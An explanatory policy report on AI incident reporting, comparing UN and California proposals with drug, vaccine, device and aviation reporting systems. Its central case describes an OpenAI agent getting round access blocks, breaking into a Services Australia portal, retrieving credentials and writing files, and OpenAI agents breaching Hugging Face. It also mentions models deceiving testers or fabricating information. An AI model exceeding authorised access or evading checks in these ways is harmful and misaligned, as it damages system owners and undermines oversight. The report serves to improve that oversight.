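# AI incident monitoring and adverse-event reporting: what UN and state reports propose and how it could work

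## What an incident reporting system is

An AI incident reporting system collects accounts of harm and near-harm from AI, looks for patterns in them, and passes the findings to people who can prevent a repeat. Medicine and aviation have run such systems for decades, but only parts of one exist for AI. A few laws require some companies to report some events, and a few public databases collect press stories. Otherwise, companies largely decide how, when and what to report, as Fischer and Presta (2026) found in *AI Goes Off Script*, an overview for the Center for European Policy Analysis.

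One well-documented case began early on Friday 19 June 2026, Australian time, while OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it never meant to release. OpenAI set the model research questions, including how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions. The model was working as an agent, meaning that it took many steps by itself with tools such as a web browser. When websites blocked its requests, it tried other ways in, and it got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public portal of Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance. According to the company statement in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model ran commands there, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model reached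 anyone's medical records.

Services Australia did not notice the Medicare breach, and OpenAI did not notice it for almost two months. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had written up the breach internally by 12 August. At 2.42 am on 10 September, the company reported a "security vulnerability" to an email address that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard of it nine days later, and Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September. In the transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), he objects to both the delay and the use of a public mailbox.

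OpenAI apologised four days later in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company had learnt it is better to inform people early, even with partial information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). No US federal law had clearly required OpenAI to tell anyone.

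### Incidents, hazards, near misses and adverse events

An *AI incident* is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. An *AI hazard* is an event or circumstance in which an AI system could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so. A *near miss* is an event that would have caused harm if not for chance or a timely intervention.

OpenAI's review of its Australian activity found that an agent broke into Services Australia, wrote data to a government server and left the agency with a forensic investigation to run. This harmed the agency, even if no patient was harmed. The review also found that agents tried and failed to get round access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body, which is a fair example of a near miss. A model that tries to deceive its users in a laboratory test, but harms nobody,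 is a hazard. CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* explains that US law contains no general duty to disclose that kind of behaviour.

Laws and databases define "incident" differently. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, lists the Medicare breach as incident 1707. Yet Fischer and Presta judge that no escape by an AI agent so far has clearly met the definition of a "critical safety incident" in SB 53, California's law on frontier developers.

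Medicine uses a deliberately looser term, *adverse event*, for a harmful occurrence after use of a product, whether or not the product caused it. The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System takes reports of possible reactions that occur after vaccination, and a doctor or patient can usually confirm only the timing. Suppose that 10 million people use a product, and that an unrelated illness strikes one person in 100,000 each month. About 100 users will fall ill every month even if the product is harmless, and every one of those cases would make a truthful report. To find out whether the product causes harm, an analyst needs to know how many people use it and how often the illness strikes people who don't, and the reports contain neither number. This is one reason why *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that the state's governor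 requested, presents adverse event reporting as a complement to randomised trials and large studies.

With AI, too, it can be hard to tell whether a product contributed to a harm that followed its use. Employees at OpenAI were alarmed by one ChatGPT user's descriptions of gun violence and urged the company to alert the police, but its leaders decided against it. Months later, in February 2026, the user allegedly killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal. A shooting after such conversations fits the medical sense of an adverse event, but the sequence of events cannot establish whether the chatbot contributed to it.

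### Who sees what

Most current proposals concern *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Laws usually identify them by the amount of computation used to train them. The EU AI Act sets the threshold at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and a US executive order, since rescinded, set it at 10²⁶.

The *developer* trains or substantially modifies such a model. A *deployer* uses it in its own product or work, as a hospital might in its appointment system. The *end user* types the question or follows the advice. Each sees different parts of what happens after release. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can look at conversations, but it passes on much less than it sees. Mint reports that OpenAI refers roughly 15 to 30 cases a year to law enforcement, and that its investigators pushed for far more referrals while its lawyers argued for users' privacy.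 The developer also rarely learns what a user did after the conversation. The deployer hears the complaints and sees the mishandled appointments but has little way to tell whether the fault lies in the model or in its own software. The user knows the most about the injury but may not know which model was involved, or that one was involved at all.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can run a copy elsewhere, and the developer loses even its partial view of how the model is used. Bommasani and colleagues therefore suggest also monitoring distribution channels, such as the sites that host models for download. They cite a 2024 index of company transparency in which developers averaged 15% for transparency about the downstream impact of their models, the lowest score of any area in the index.

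Harm can also affect someone who is none of these. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, detected an intrusion in July 2026 and reported it to the police. It had a log of more than 17,000 events and could reconstruct the timeline in hours. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July, Hugging Face said that an autonomous AI agent was responsible, but it could not say whose model the agent ran on. Five days later OpenAI announced that the models were its own, as The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A full account needed information from both companies, because Hugging Face knew what had happened on its machines and OpenAI could establish where the agents came from.

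### Ways of collecting reports

In *passive reporting*, the receiving body (the agency or organisation to which reports go) waits for others to submit them. Bommasani and colleagues count this as an advantage because the agency avoids the cost of continuous monitoring and a company bears a reporting cost only when something goes wrong. The drawback is that when few reports arrive, the receiving body can't tell whether there were few incidents or people didn't report them.

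In *active surveillance*, the monitoring body itself searches records, or examines how systems are used, for signs of harm. OpenAI's security team did something similar when it reviewed its own records of what the company described as billions of agent runs. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that searches the world's news with a machine-learning model. One entry, *ChatGPT Health Delivers Inaccurate and Alarmist Health Assessments from Apple Health Data* (2026), summarises tests by The Washington Post and gives a reason for labelling the story an incident or a hazard. Such a search costs companies nothing and needs nobody's cooperation, but it finds only what journalists have already reported. It could not have detected the Medicare breach in the three months before the press reported it.

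Schemes also differ in whether anyone has to report. A *mandatory* scheme requires particular parties to report, and a *voluntary* one invites reports. OpenAI started a voluntary scheme in September 2026 and released six previously undisclosed cases from the preceding six months, including models withholding information from users or making it up, as the Czech newspaper HN reported in *OpenAI se snaží mírnit obavy z umělé inteligence*. The company said it would lean towards publishing even when it was unsure what an event meant, but it set this rule itself and can change it. *Mixed* schemes usually require businesses to report and let the public report voluntarily. The web portal of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accepts both mandatory and voluntary reports, and the California report favours the same mixture for AI.

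### Four design choices

Bommasani and colleagues reduce the design of any scheme to four choices.

- **Which events.** The scheme has to state the conditions that trigger a report, in terms of harm that has occurred or of some other unintended outcome. A rule that asked only about injuries or exposed medical records would probably have left out the Medicare breach.
- **What information.** The scheme fixes the contents and format of a report, and whether the reporter's name stays confidential. NASA, the US space agency, collects confidential reports of aviation safety incidents on behalf of the aviation regulator, so that pilots and others can write candidly.
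- **Who reports.** Manufacturers, practitioners, users or anyone affected may have a duty to report or merely permission. Opening the door wider brings in more of the events that companies miss, along with more unreliable submissions that somebody has to read.
- **Who receives.** Reports, or summaries of them, can go to enforcement agencies, to agencies with no power to punish, to other companies or to the public.

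The choices constrain one another. A company will write more freely to a body that cannot fine it, but that body then has to persuade somebody else to act. In June 2026 nobody had made these choices for a case like the Medicare breach, so OpenAI made all four itself. It decided that the event deserved a notice, chose what to include, had its own security team send it, and picked the inbox it went to.

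### From event to feedback

A report passes through several stages, and each can add delay. The first is the *event*, and the second is *notice*, when somebody realises that the event happened. In the Medicare case, notice took up to 54 days. *Filing*, which means sending the report, took another 29 days.

That first email also said that OpenAI's review had found no evidence of access to credentials, but the company's statement 18 days later listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Kwon's advice to report early with partial information is sound, but early reports will contain errors like this one, so a scheme that encourages them has to let reporters correct themselves without embarrassment.

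*Triage* is the sorting of reports by urgency and credibility. Services Australia's staff found the email on a Friday afternoon during a daily inbox check, almost 36 hours after it arrived. They began verifying the claim on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday 15 September, the same day the agency informed the Australian Cyber Security Centre.

*Analysis* means working out why the event happened and whether it resembles others. A *signal* is a pattern in reports that suggests a new risk and calls for investigation. Services Australia had only one email about one portal, so it could not detect a signal. But OpenAI's review had found its models active on the systems of four Australian bodies, including a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales and the Victorian health department, where agents used an exposed access key to query a reporting system. Together, these cases suggest a model that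 keeps trying when a statistic is hard to get. A receiving body can compare such cases only if all the reports reach it.

*Correction* means removing whatever allowed the event. Services Australia hardened its systems, and OpenAI told the parliamentary hearing that it would now notify affected parties immediately, monitor models more closely during training, and review its agents' test activity back to November 2025.

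Finally, *feedback* means telling the original reporter, and others who face the same risk, what was learned. The Medicare breach was discovered through an improvised version of this. Hugging Face published its disclosure in July without knowing who had attacked it. OpenAI traced the attack to its own models and only then began the search of earlier runs that uncovered the Australian cases. Without Hugging Face's disclosure, the June breach might have stayed unknown.

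### Testing, flaw disclosure and lawsuits

Developers test models before release to learn what they might do. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that reliable testing has become harder, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Tests can therefore miss dangerous capabilities, and incident reporting is a way to catch the resulting incidents afterwards. The California report describes adverse event reporting as monitoring after deployment, but in the Medicare case OpenAI's model did its damage during training and evaluation, so a scheme covering only released products would have missed it.

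*Flaw disclosure* concerns a weakness that somebody has found, often before it has harmed anyone. A researcher who discovers a wording that defeats a chatbot's safeguards has found a flaw, even if no incident has occurred. Other companies still need to know about it, since the same wording may work on their models. CISA runs one programme for cyber incidents and a separate one through which researchers report vulnerabilities to government agencies. OpenAI's email to Services Australia described an intrusion that had already taken place, but it arrived as a vulnerability tip rather than an incident report, so the agency's staff started checking whether the vulnerability was real.

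A lawsuit is meant to assign responsibility for one past incident and, often, to win compensation. Families of the Tumbler Ridge victims have filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging wrongful death, negligence, and aiding and abetting the shooting. They will have to show that the company was at fault, whereas someone who files an incident report does not. This difference matters especially for AI agents, because the main US anti-hacking statute requires proof that an attacker *intentionally* entered a computer without authorisation, and Fischer and Presta point out that when an AI system acts by itself there may be no clear culprit.

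## What the UN and California reports propose, and why

Advisers to the United Nations and to the state of California have both called for AI incident reporting, for much the same reasons, but their proposals differ greatly. The UN's advisers first proposed a global system of monitoring and emergency response. They later proposed an invitation to share incidents voluntarily, which the member states then left out. California's advisers outlined a scheme that a single government could run and that would require developers to report incidents.

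### The UN advisory body

The UN Secretary-General set up a High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023, with members from government, business, universities and civil society. Its *Interim Report* (2023) listed seven functions that an international regime for AI should perform, one of which was to monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate emergency response. The members were concerned about large dangers, including easier access to weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure, bots that damage markets, and an AI that escapes control. They argued that because AI tools can cross borders instantly, the world needs a shared ability to spot such disruptions and respond quickly.

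As models for reporting, they suggested the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), through which states reassure one another about nuclear safety and security, and the World Health Organization's disease surveillance. They also floated a "techno-prudential" framework, by analogy with the rules that central banks use to protect the financial system as a whole.

They estimated that regular scientific assessments could begin within 6 to 12 months. They expected mechanisms for sharing information and a standing emergency capacity to take more than 36 months, which means after December 2026 if counted from publication.

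Nine months later the same advisers asked for much less. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, recommended a policy dialogue twice a year alongside existing UN meetings, partly so that participants could voluntarily share significant incidents that "stretched or exceeded the capacity of State agencies to respond". Separate workshops could discuss thresholds for tracking and reporting incidents. The advisers did not recommend an agency to receive reports. Their consultations had persuaded them that nobody had yet made the case for a body with reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement powers, and that member states had little interest in an expensive new organisation.

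The test is odd because it measures how well a government coped rather than how much harm occurred. The Medicare breach might well have failed to qualify, because staff at Services Australia confirmed the intrusion within days of reading OpenAI's email. The same breach could have qualified in a country with no cybersecurity agency.

A more basic problem is that a government can share only what it knows, and Australia's government did not know about the breach for 83 days. Companies could have attended the proposed dialogue, but the recommendation did not require them to share anything there. It would have helped governments share information with each other, but in the Medicare case the information had not left a company.

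The advisers wrote that if the risks become more serious and more concentrated, states might need a stronger institution with real powers, which could receive and investigate reports of incidents or misuse. They named developments that might justify the change, such as the prospect of AI systems that nobody can contain, or the release of systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state. The intrusion at Hugging Face briefly looked like a case of untraceable AI, until OpenAI identified the models as its own.

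The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI also acknowledged the limits of the nuclear comparison. States control much of the material and infrastructure that nuclear weapons require, while the most powerful AI is spread across industry as well as governments. A state that reports to the IAEA describes facilities it owns or licenses. To report an AI incident, most states would first have to get the facts from a company, often a foreign one.

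### What the member states kept

When the General Assembly created the dialogue on 26 August 2025, it dropped the incident-sharing item. Its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), usually cited as resolution 79/325, describes a platform to discuss cooperation and "share best practices and lessons learned". It lists seven themes, from gaps in capacity to open-source software, none of which mentions incidents. A delegation could still present an incident as a lesson learned, or raise one under the theme of safe, secure and trustworthy AI, but no delegation is required to do so and no one is assigned to collect such cases.

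The member states also scaled back other parts of the plan. The dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, the UN Secretariat supports it from existing resources, and it does not cover military AI.

The resolution gives no reason for the omission, but one plausible explanation is the difficulty of getting every country to agree. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) observes that including every country gives the UN process its legitimacy but also makes agreement on substance harder. The member states adopted the resolution by consensus, so a single determined objector could have blocked an item. Incident sharing is easy to object to because most frontier developers are in two countries, and a report about one of their models could embarrass the developer's home government.

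### The scientific panel and the Geneva dialogue

Resolution 79/325 also created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 experts. The panel's preliminary report (2026) treats incident reporting as one part of *continuous measurement*, which means tracking how a system behaves after release, with real users and tasks. The other parts are anonymised usage data from developers and outcomes that users report.

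Combining usage data with incident reports makes sense because usage data could supply the number of users, which the reports lack. But the panel points out that developers have no common standard for analysing usage while protecting privacy, and that they cannot see how people use downloaded models.

The UN panel notes that larger AI incident databases would mirror established practice in other high-consequence industries. It does not go as far as recommending them, because the General Assembly told it to be relevant to policy without prescribing any. Its definition, like the California report's, covers only what happens after release, so it would miss a case like the Medicare breach.

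The panel presented these findings in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, at the first session of the dialogue. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. One speaker called for "minimum practical compatibility" between countries in several areas, including incident reporting, and said each country could phase in the work as its institutions allow, according to a United Nations transcript. FES Geneva's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes an expert meeting that launched a study of eight jurisdictions, including the United States, China and the European Union. The study listed incident reporting among the areas where their efforts converge.

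Little of this reached the headline conclusions. The session's two co-chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page from the UN's office for digital technologies (ODET), reproduces the four areas where the co-chairs saw agreement emerging, none of which concerns incidents. The four are AI's promise for development when countries weigh it against the risks, the gaps in infrastructure and skills between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation.

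The next session is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and the Republic of Korea, must first hold consultations to agree on priority areas for governance. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that the result will feed into a UN review in September 2027. The General Assembly may reconsider the dialogue's terms during that review, so governments that want incident sharing restored have two chances within a year to argue for it.

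Smaller groups of countries may agree on incident reporting sooner. Incident sharing was among the main AI topics at a summit that France hosted in 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. But smaller groups leave out many of the countries that would find reporting hardest. eTrade for all lists incident reporting among the areas where developing countries need help, and quotes the researcher Urvashi Aneja, who calls the lack of oversight capacity one of the least-discussed AI divides.

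### The California proposal

California's advisers had an easier task because they were writing for one government that can pass laws. They published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses and finished in June. Their chapter on adverse event reporting builds on an earlier recommendation, "Improve Monitoring of Emerging Risks from AI through Adverse Event Reporting", from the National AI Advisory Committee, which advised the US president. Some of the same people wrote both the recommendation and the California report, so the two should not count as independent endorsements.

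Bommasani and colleagues expect four benefits:

- **Unforeseen harms.** A scheme can define incidents by their results, such as damage to life, property or finances. Regulators then learn about dangers that they never thought to list.
- **Earlier fixes.** A company that learns of a widespread fault may correct it before it causes an accident or a recall. Pooled reports can also expose a weakness that several companies' systems share.
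- **Coordination.** Standard forms and channels get information to the people who can act on it, and give government and industry a common picture of the risks.
- **Low cost.** They expect reporting to be cheaper than other ways of measuring and reducing AI risk, both for companies and for the agency in charge.

They also describe three difficulties. The reporting criteria have to be broad enough to catch unexpected incidents but narrow enough for the results to be meaningful. An agency needs staff and money every year to read and investigate the reports it receives. And people often fail to report even when the law requires it, as has happened with vaccine reactions.

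Their recommendations follow from these difficulties. The state should start with a small, tightly defined set of harms, because reporting schemes in other fields have lost useful reports among irrelevant ones. It can widen the criteria later, much as California has repeatedly amended its data breach law to cover more kinds of information as new threats appeared. Reporting should be mandatory for developers, as SB 53 later made it for a narrow class of events, and voluntary for users. The agency that collects reports should pass them to agencies that know the sector. Those agencies should use their existing powers and ask for new ones where the reports reveal a gap.

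Suppose a chatbot in a pharmacy's app starts recommending double doses of a common drug. A patient who notices could file a voluntary report. The developer would have to file one if the harm met the reporting criteria. The receiving agency would forward both reports to the pharmacy regulator, which could order the pharmacy to switch the feature off without waiting for an AI law. The agency could also send an anonymised warning to other developers, whose models might make the same mistake.

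This plan is far more likely than the UN's to bring in information that governments don't already have. Its reach is limited, though. A California agency could have required OpenAI to report an attack on an Australian server, but Australia would have learned of it only if the agency passed the report on.

### The case for reporting

The UN and California advisers both argue that a government that wants to manage the risks of AI should begin by collecting reports. They make four claims: developers know more about their systems than governments do, tests before release miss some harms, reports from actual use reveal harms that nobody foresaw, and collecting reports costs less than other kinds of regulation. The conclusion follows if all four are true, but some are more convincing than others.

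#### Developers know more than governments

The interim report of the UN AI Advisory Body described a widening gap in understanding between the companies that develop AI and the officials who would regulate it, which in many places leaves companies to police themselves. Little had changed by July 2026, when the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that companies largely design the safety evaluations of their own models, and that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. In 2024, major developers also scored low on the transparency index that California's advisers cite, averaging 34% for openness about training data and 31% for openness about how they reduce risks.

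But a developer can hold evidence of an incident without knowing it. OpenAI's systems contained the evidence of the Medicare breach for almost two months before anyone at the company noticed. A legal duty to report would have changed nothing during that time, because nobody knew there was anything to report. Bommasani and colleagues write that reporters must be equipped to monitor for the events they are meant to report. They also want legal protection for outside researchers who test models, since developers alone cannot fully understand the risks. A duty to report would therefore be much more useful if it came with a duty to monitor for incidents.

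#### Tests before release miss harms

The scientific panel gives several reasons why good test results can mislead. A model may have memorised the answers during training. Many tests have become too easy to distinguish between strong models. For example, the best score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95%. Some models recognise tests and deceive the people running them. Agents are even harder to assess because they carry out long tasks with tools and may interact with other agents in ways that no test covered.

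All this shows that tests can fail, but not how much harm they miss. The only way to find that out is to collect evidence after release, which is an argument for reporting. But the same weaknesses can affect reports. If a model can hide a behaviour from professional testers, ordinary users may well miss it too and so be unable to report it.

One of the California proposals is hard to reconcile with this step. To encourage careful testing, Bommasani and colleagues suggest that a developer who does enough verifiable testing before release, and publishes a summary, could be exempt from mandatory reporting. The exemption would reward good practice, but if reporting exists to catch what tests miss, it would remove reporting in the cases where everyone is relying on the tests. A safer reward would be a shorter reporting form or a lighter penalty for filing late.

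#### Reports reveal harms nobody foresaw

Defining incidents by their results is a sensible way to catch harms that nobody predicted. The scientific panel says that researchers have linked sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users even when they are wrong, to severe mental health incidents and some deaths. A lawmaker listing AI dangers a few years ago might easily have left out sycophancy, but a rule covering any death in which an AI system may have played a part would still have applied to those deaths.

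One report can also lead to others, as when Hugging Face's disclosure led OpenAI to the Australian breaches. But that is a single case, and it depended on a victim that could detect the attack and was willing to publish.

California's advisers also want to begin with a narrow list of harms, which makes unexpected harms harder to find. They answer that the agency should review the reports often, look for new kinds of risk and widen the criteria when it finds them. But companies tend to report what the law requires and little more. If the criteria cover only injuries and large financial losses, reviewing the mandatory reports won't reveal much about other kinds of harm.

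Reports of unexpected problems would have to come from users, who report voluntarily, and from outside researchers. If a government dropped the public form to save money but still required developers to report, it would be keeping the part of the scheme least likely to reveal anything new.

#### Reporting costs less than other rules

California's advisers expect that with passive collection, the agency won't have to monitor constantly and companies will incur costs only when something goes wrong. The agency can also ask for more paperwork after a serious incident than after a minor one, and online forms reduce the work.

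Their own figures make this look optimistic. They cite an estimate that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency will need billions of dollars over ten years to administer and review mandatory reports of cyber incidents. They argue that the benefits probably far exceed the cost because cyber incidents do so much damage. But the cost should be compared with the damage that reporting prevents, not with the total damage. If a scheme costs $2 billion over a decade and the incidents it covers do $100 billion of damage, it breaks even when it prevents 2% of that damage. That may be easy to achieve, but somebody has to show that the scheme achieves it.

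An AI scheme could cost much less or just as much, depending mostly on who is allowed to file. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a small office could handle their mandatory reports. Reports from the public could require many more staff. According to the scientific panel, more than a billion people use conversational AI every week. If one in 100,000 of them filed a report each year, and each report took an hour to read, the 10,000 reports would occupy about six full-time staff. If one in 1,000 filed, the million reports would need more than 500. Checking the reports would take longer than reading them. Services Australia's staff took four days to confirm what a single email said, even though it came from the company responsible.

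Companies also pay for reporting in years when nothing goes wrong, because a developer has to monitor its systems all the time to notice a reportable event. OpenAI had to review billions of agent runs to find a few intrusions. Passive collection saves the government money partly by leaving this work to companies. That may be fair, since they profit from the systems and hold the data.

Even so, reporting probably compares well with other rules. An agency that licensed or tested each model itself would need scarce experts and would delay every developer, including those whose models never harm anyone. A modest reporting scheme for frontier developers would almost certainly cost less. A scheme that accepts reports from the public and investigates them is the most likely to find something new, but the claim that it would cost less is much weaker.

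#### Reports may arrive too late

If the main worry is a sudden catastrophe, a serious objection to incident reporting is that a report describes something that has already happened. The UN's own experts give grounds for this objection. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI warned that AI systems are so fast, autonomous and opaque that governments may respond too late if they wait for a threat to emerge. The scientific panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence to make good decisions but may not have it until the time to decide has passed.

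The objection matters less when a harm repeats. Suppose a faulty product injures ten people a week. If the first report arrives after 83 days, as in the Medicare case, about 120 people will already have been hurt, but a quick fix would still protect everyone who would have been hurt later. If the harm is a single event that kills thousands of people in a day, a report helps only those who might face a second one.

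Incident reporting needs other measures alongside it. The UN advisory body's interim proposal combined reporting with an emergency response capacity that included off-switches. When the body narrowed its plan, it left emergency response to an agency that may never be created. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes closed-door talks on two priorities, enforceable red lines for AI and the institutions that countries would need to prevent serious incidents and prepare for them.

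Reporting can still help if it covers the events that come before a disaster, because large accidents often follow smaller failures of the same kind. OpenAI's models got into the Medicare portal in June and into Hugging Face's systems in July. If OpenAI had noticed the first intrusion at once, it would have had some warning that its agents were breaking into other people's computers.

This is a problem for the advice to start with a narrow set of harms, because a scheme limited to injuries or losses would exclude most of the near misses and hazards that might warn of something worse. Narrow criteria could instead list specific events to report whether or not anyone gets hurt, such as an AI agent entering a system without permission or a model disabling its own monitoring. This would keep the number of reports manageable and still give the receiving body a chance to act before harm occurs.

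## How medicine, aviation and road safety collect reports

US medical device manufacturers must report some malfunctions that hurt nobody, and NASA receives thousands of reports a month about flights that mostly ended safely. These systems therefore collect early warnings that a rule limited to injuries and losses would miss. But they also rely on things their industries already had before reporting began, such as licences, labels and batch numbers, so they are harder to copy for AI than the proposals suggest.

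### Drugs

A company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new drug in the United States, and it must keep monitoring the drug's safety after approval. The federal rule *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, published in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires the company to promptly review safety information it receives from any country and any source, including unpublished papers, and to have written procedures for surveillance.

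A drug company has to report an event to FDA within 15 calendar days if the event is both serious and unexpected. *Serious* covers death, a threat to life, a hospital stay, lasting disability, birth defects and some other events that doctors judge comparable. *Unexpected* means the drug's label doesn't list the event, or lists only a milder or vaguer version of it. For example, the death of liver tissue is unexpected if the label mentions only raised liver enzymes. The company has to report the event even if it doesn't believe the drug was responsible. It reports other events in batches, every quarter for the first three years after approval and once a year after that.

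Because the drug's label lists known side effects, the company and FDA can set those aside and look first at unexpected ones. The form also helps, with fields for the dose, the lot number, and whether the symptoms stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug and came back when the patient started again. Stopping and restarting the drug is a crude experiment on one person, but the result is one of the few clues to cause that a single report can contain.

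Doctors and patients may report drug reactions but generally don't have to. A company that reports a reaction can still deny that its drug did any harm, because under the rule a report is not necessarily an admission. A company that fails to report or keep records can lose its approval to sell the drug.

Such reports led Bayer to withdraw the cholesterol drug cerivastatin, sold as Baycol, in August 2001. By then FDA had received reports of 31 deaths in the United States from a severe breakdown of muscle tissue in people taking it. Other drugs of the same type occasionally caused the same condition, but FDA received reports of fatal cases much more often for Baycol. The reports were persuasive partly because FDA could compare Baycol with similar drugs and knew roughly how many prescriptions doctors had written for each.

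For years FDA kept drug reports in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). On 11 March 2026 it launched a replacement, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which is meant to hold reports on every type of product the agency regulates. According to FDA, the old arrangement handled about 6 million reports a year in seven databases and cost about $37 million a year to operate. That is only about $6 a report, though it appears to cover the databases rather than the experts who read the reports. FDA now publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly. The duty to file hasn't changed, at least for devices, according to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026).

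### Vaccines

The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which FDA runs with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), accepts reports from anyone. Doctors and others who give vaccines must by law report certain events. FDA's *Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) Questions and Answers* describes a table that lists the reportable events for each vaccine and how soon after vaccination each must occur to count. A nurse can therefore check whether a case qualifies without deciding what caused it. Manufacturers must report every adverse event that comes to their attention, according to the VAERS website.

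*Factors associated with serious adverse event following immunization* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 50,655 reports of adverse events after immunization from 2025, of which just under 10% were serious. The monthly total peaked at 7,492 in October, when many Americans get flu and COVID-19 shots. A fifth of the reports lacked the patient's age, and 45% didn't record whether the patient had recovered.

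CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* warns that publicity alone can raise the number of reports, because people who hear about side effects are more likely to report any illness that follows a shot. When analysts see an unusual pattern, they can test it in other systems, such as the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which uses health records. Depending on the results, FDA can change the label, warn doctors and the public, or require the manufacturer to do more research.

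This process worked quickly in 1999. RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants, had been on the US market for less than a year when VAERS received 15 reports of intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it. Trials before approval had shown inconclusive signs of the problem. In July CDC recommended that doctors stop giving the vaccine while it investigated, and in October the manufacturer withdrew it. Later estimates put the risk at around one case in 10,000 infants, which is hard to detect in a trial of ordinary size.

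Fifteen reports were enough because the condition is rare and distinctive, and doctors already knew to look for it. A vaccine that slightly raised the risk of a common illness would have been much harder to catch this way. The same is likely true of AI. Reviewers would notice a handful of reports about agents breaking into government servers but could easily overlook a handful about chatbots giving mediocre medical advice.

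### Medical devices

The rules for medical devices set different duties for manufacturers, importers and the facilities that use the devices. FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* gives the following deadlines, all counted from the day the reporter becomes aware of the event.

| Who must report | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | FDA | 30 calendar days |
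| Manufacturer | Events that need action to prevent substantial harm to public health, or that FDA has singled out | FDA | 5 working days |
| Importer | Deaths and serious injuries | FDA and the manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Importer | Some malfunctions | The manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Hospital, nursing home or similar facility | Deaths | FDA and the manufacturer | 10 working days |
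| Hospital, nursing home or similar facility | Serious injuries | The manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |

A medical device manufacturer must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. This is probably the most useful rule to adopt for AI, because it covers hazards and near misses without requiring a report of every fault. But someone has to judge whether a recurrence would be likely to cause serious harm, and a company has an obvious incentive to underestimate that risk. Hospitals don't have to report malfunctions, although their staff are often the first to see them.

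The FDA has stored these reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), which it planned to move into AEMS by the end of May 2026. Chen (2026), in *FDA MAUDE Trends 2020–2025*, counted 14.4 million reports over six years, more than half of them about diabetes devices. When one type of product can account for half of all reports, the number of reports is a poor measure of danger.

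For about 20 years, the FDA let some device manufacturers file summaries through a separate programme, which kept many device failures out of public view. It closed the programme in 2019 and released millions of reports, as Citeline's *FDA Ends Summary Reporting Program, Releases 20 Years Of Adverse Events* recounts. Some manufacturers can still send quarterly summaries of malfunctions under a newer scheme.

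Reports about infusion pumps, the machines that deliver drugs and fluids into a patient's veins, led to a lasting change. FDA received about 56,000 of these reports from 2005 to 2009, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls in the same period. The agency found similar faults across several manufacturers, including software that failed to sound an alarm when something went wrong. Single recalls would not have exposed this weakness in how the whole industry designed its pumps. In April 2010, FDA announced that it would ask for more safety evidence before new pumps reached the market.

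### NASA and the immunity bargain

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded by inviting reports of such mistakes. Pilots were wary, because the FAA could fine them or suspend their licences for what they admitted. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) on the FAA's behalf.

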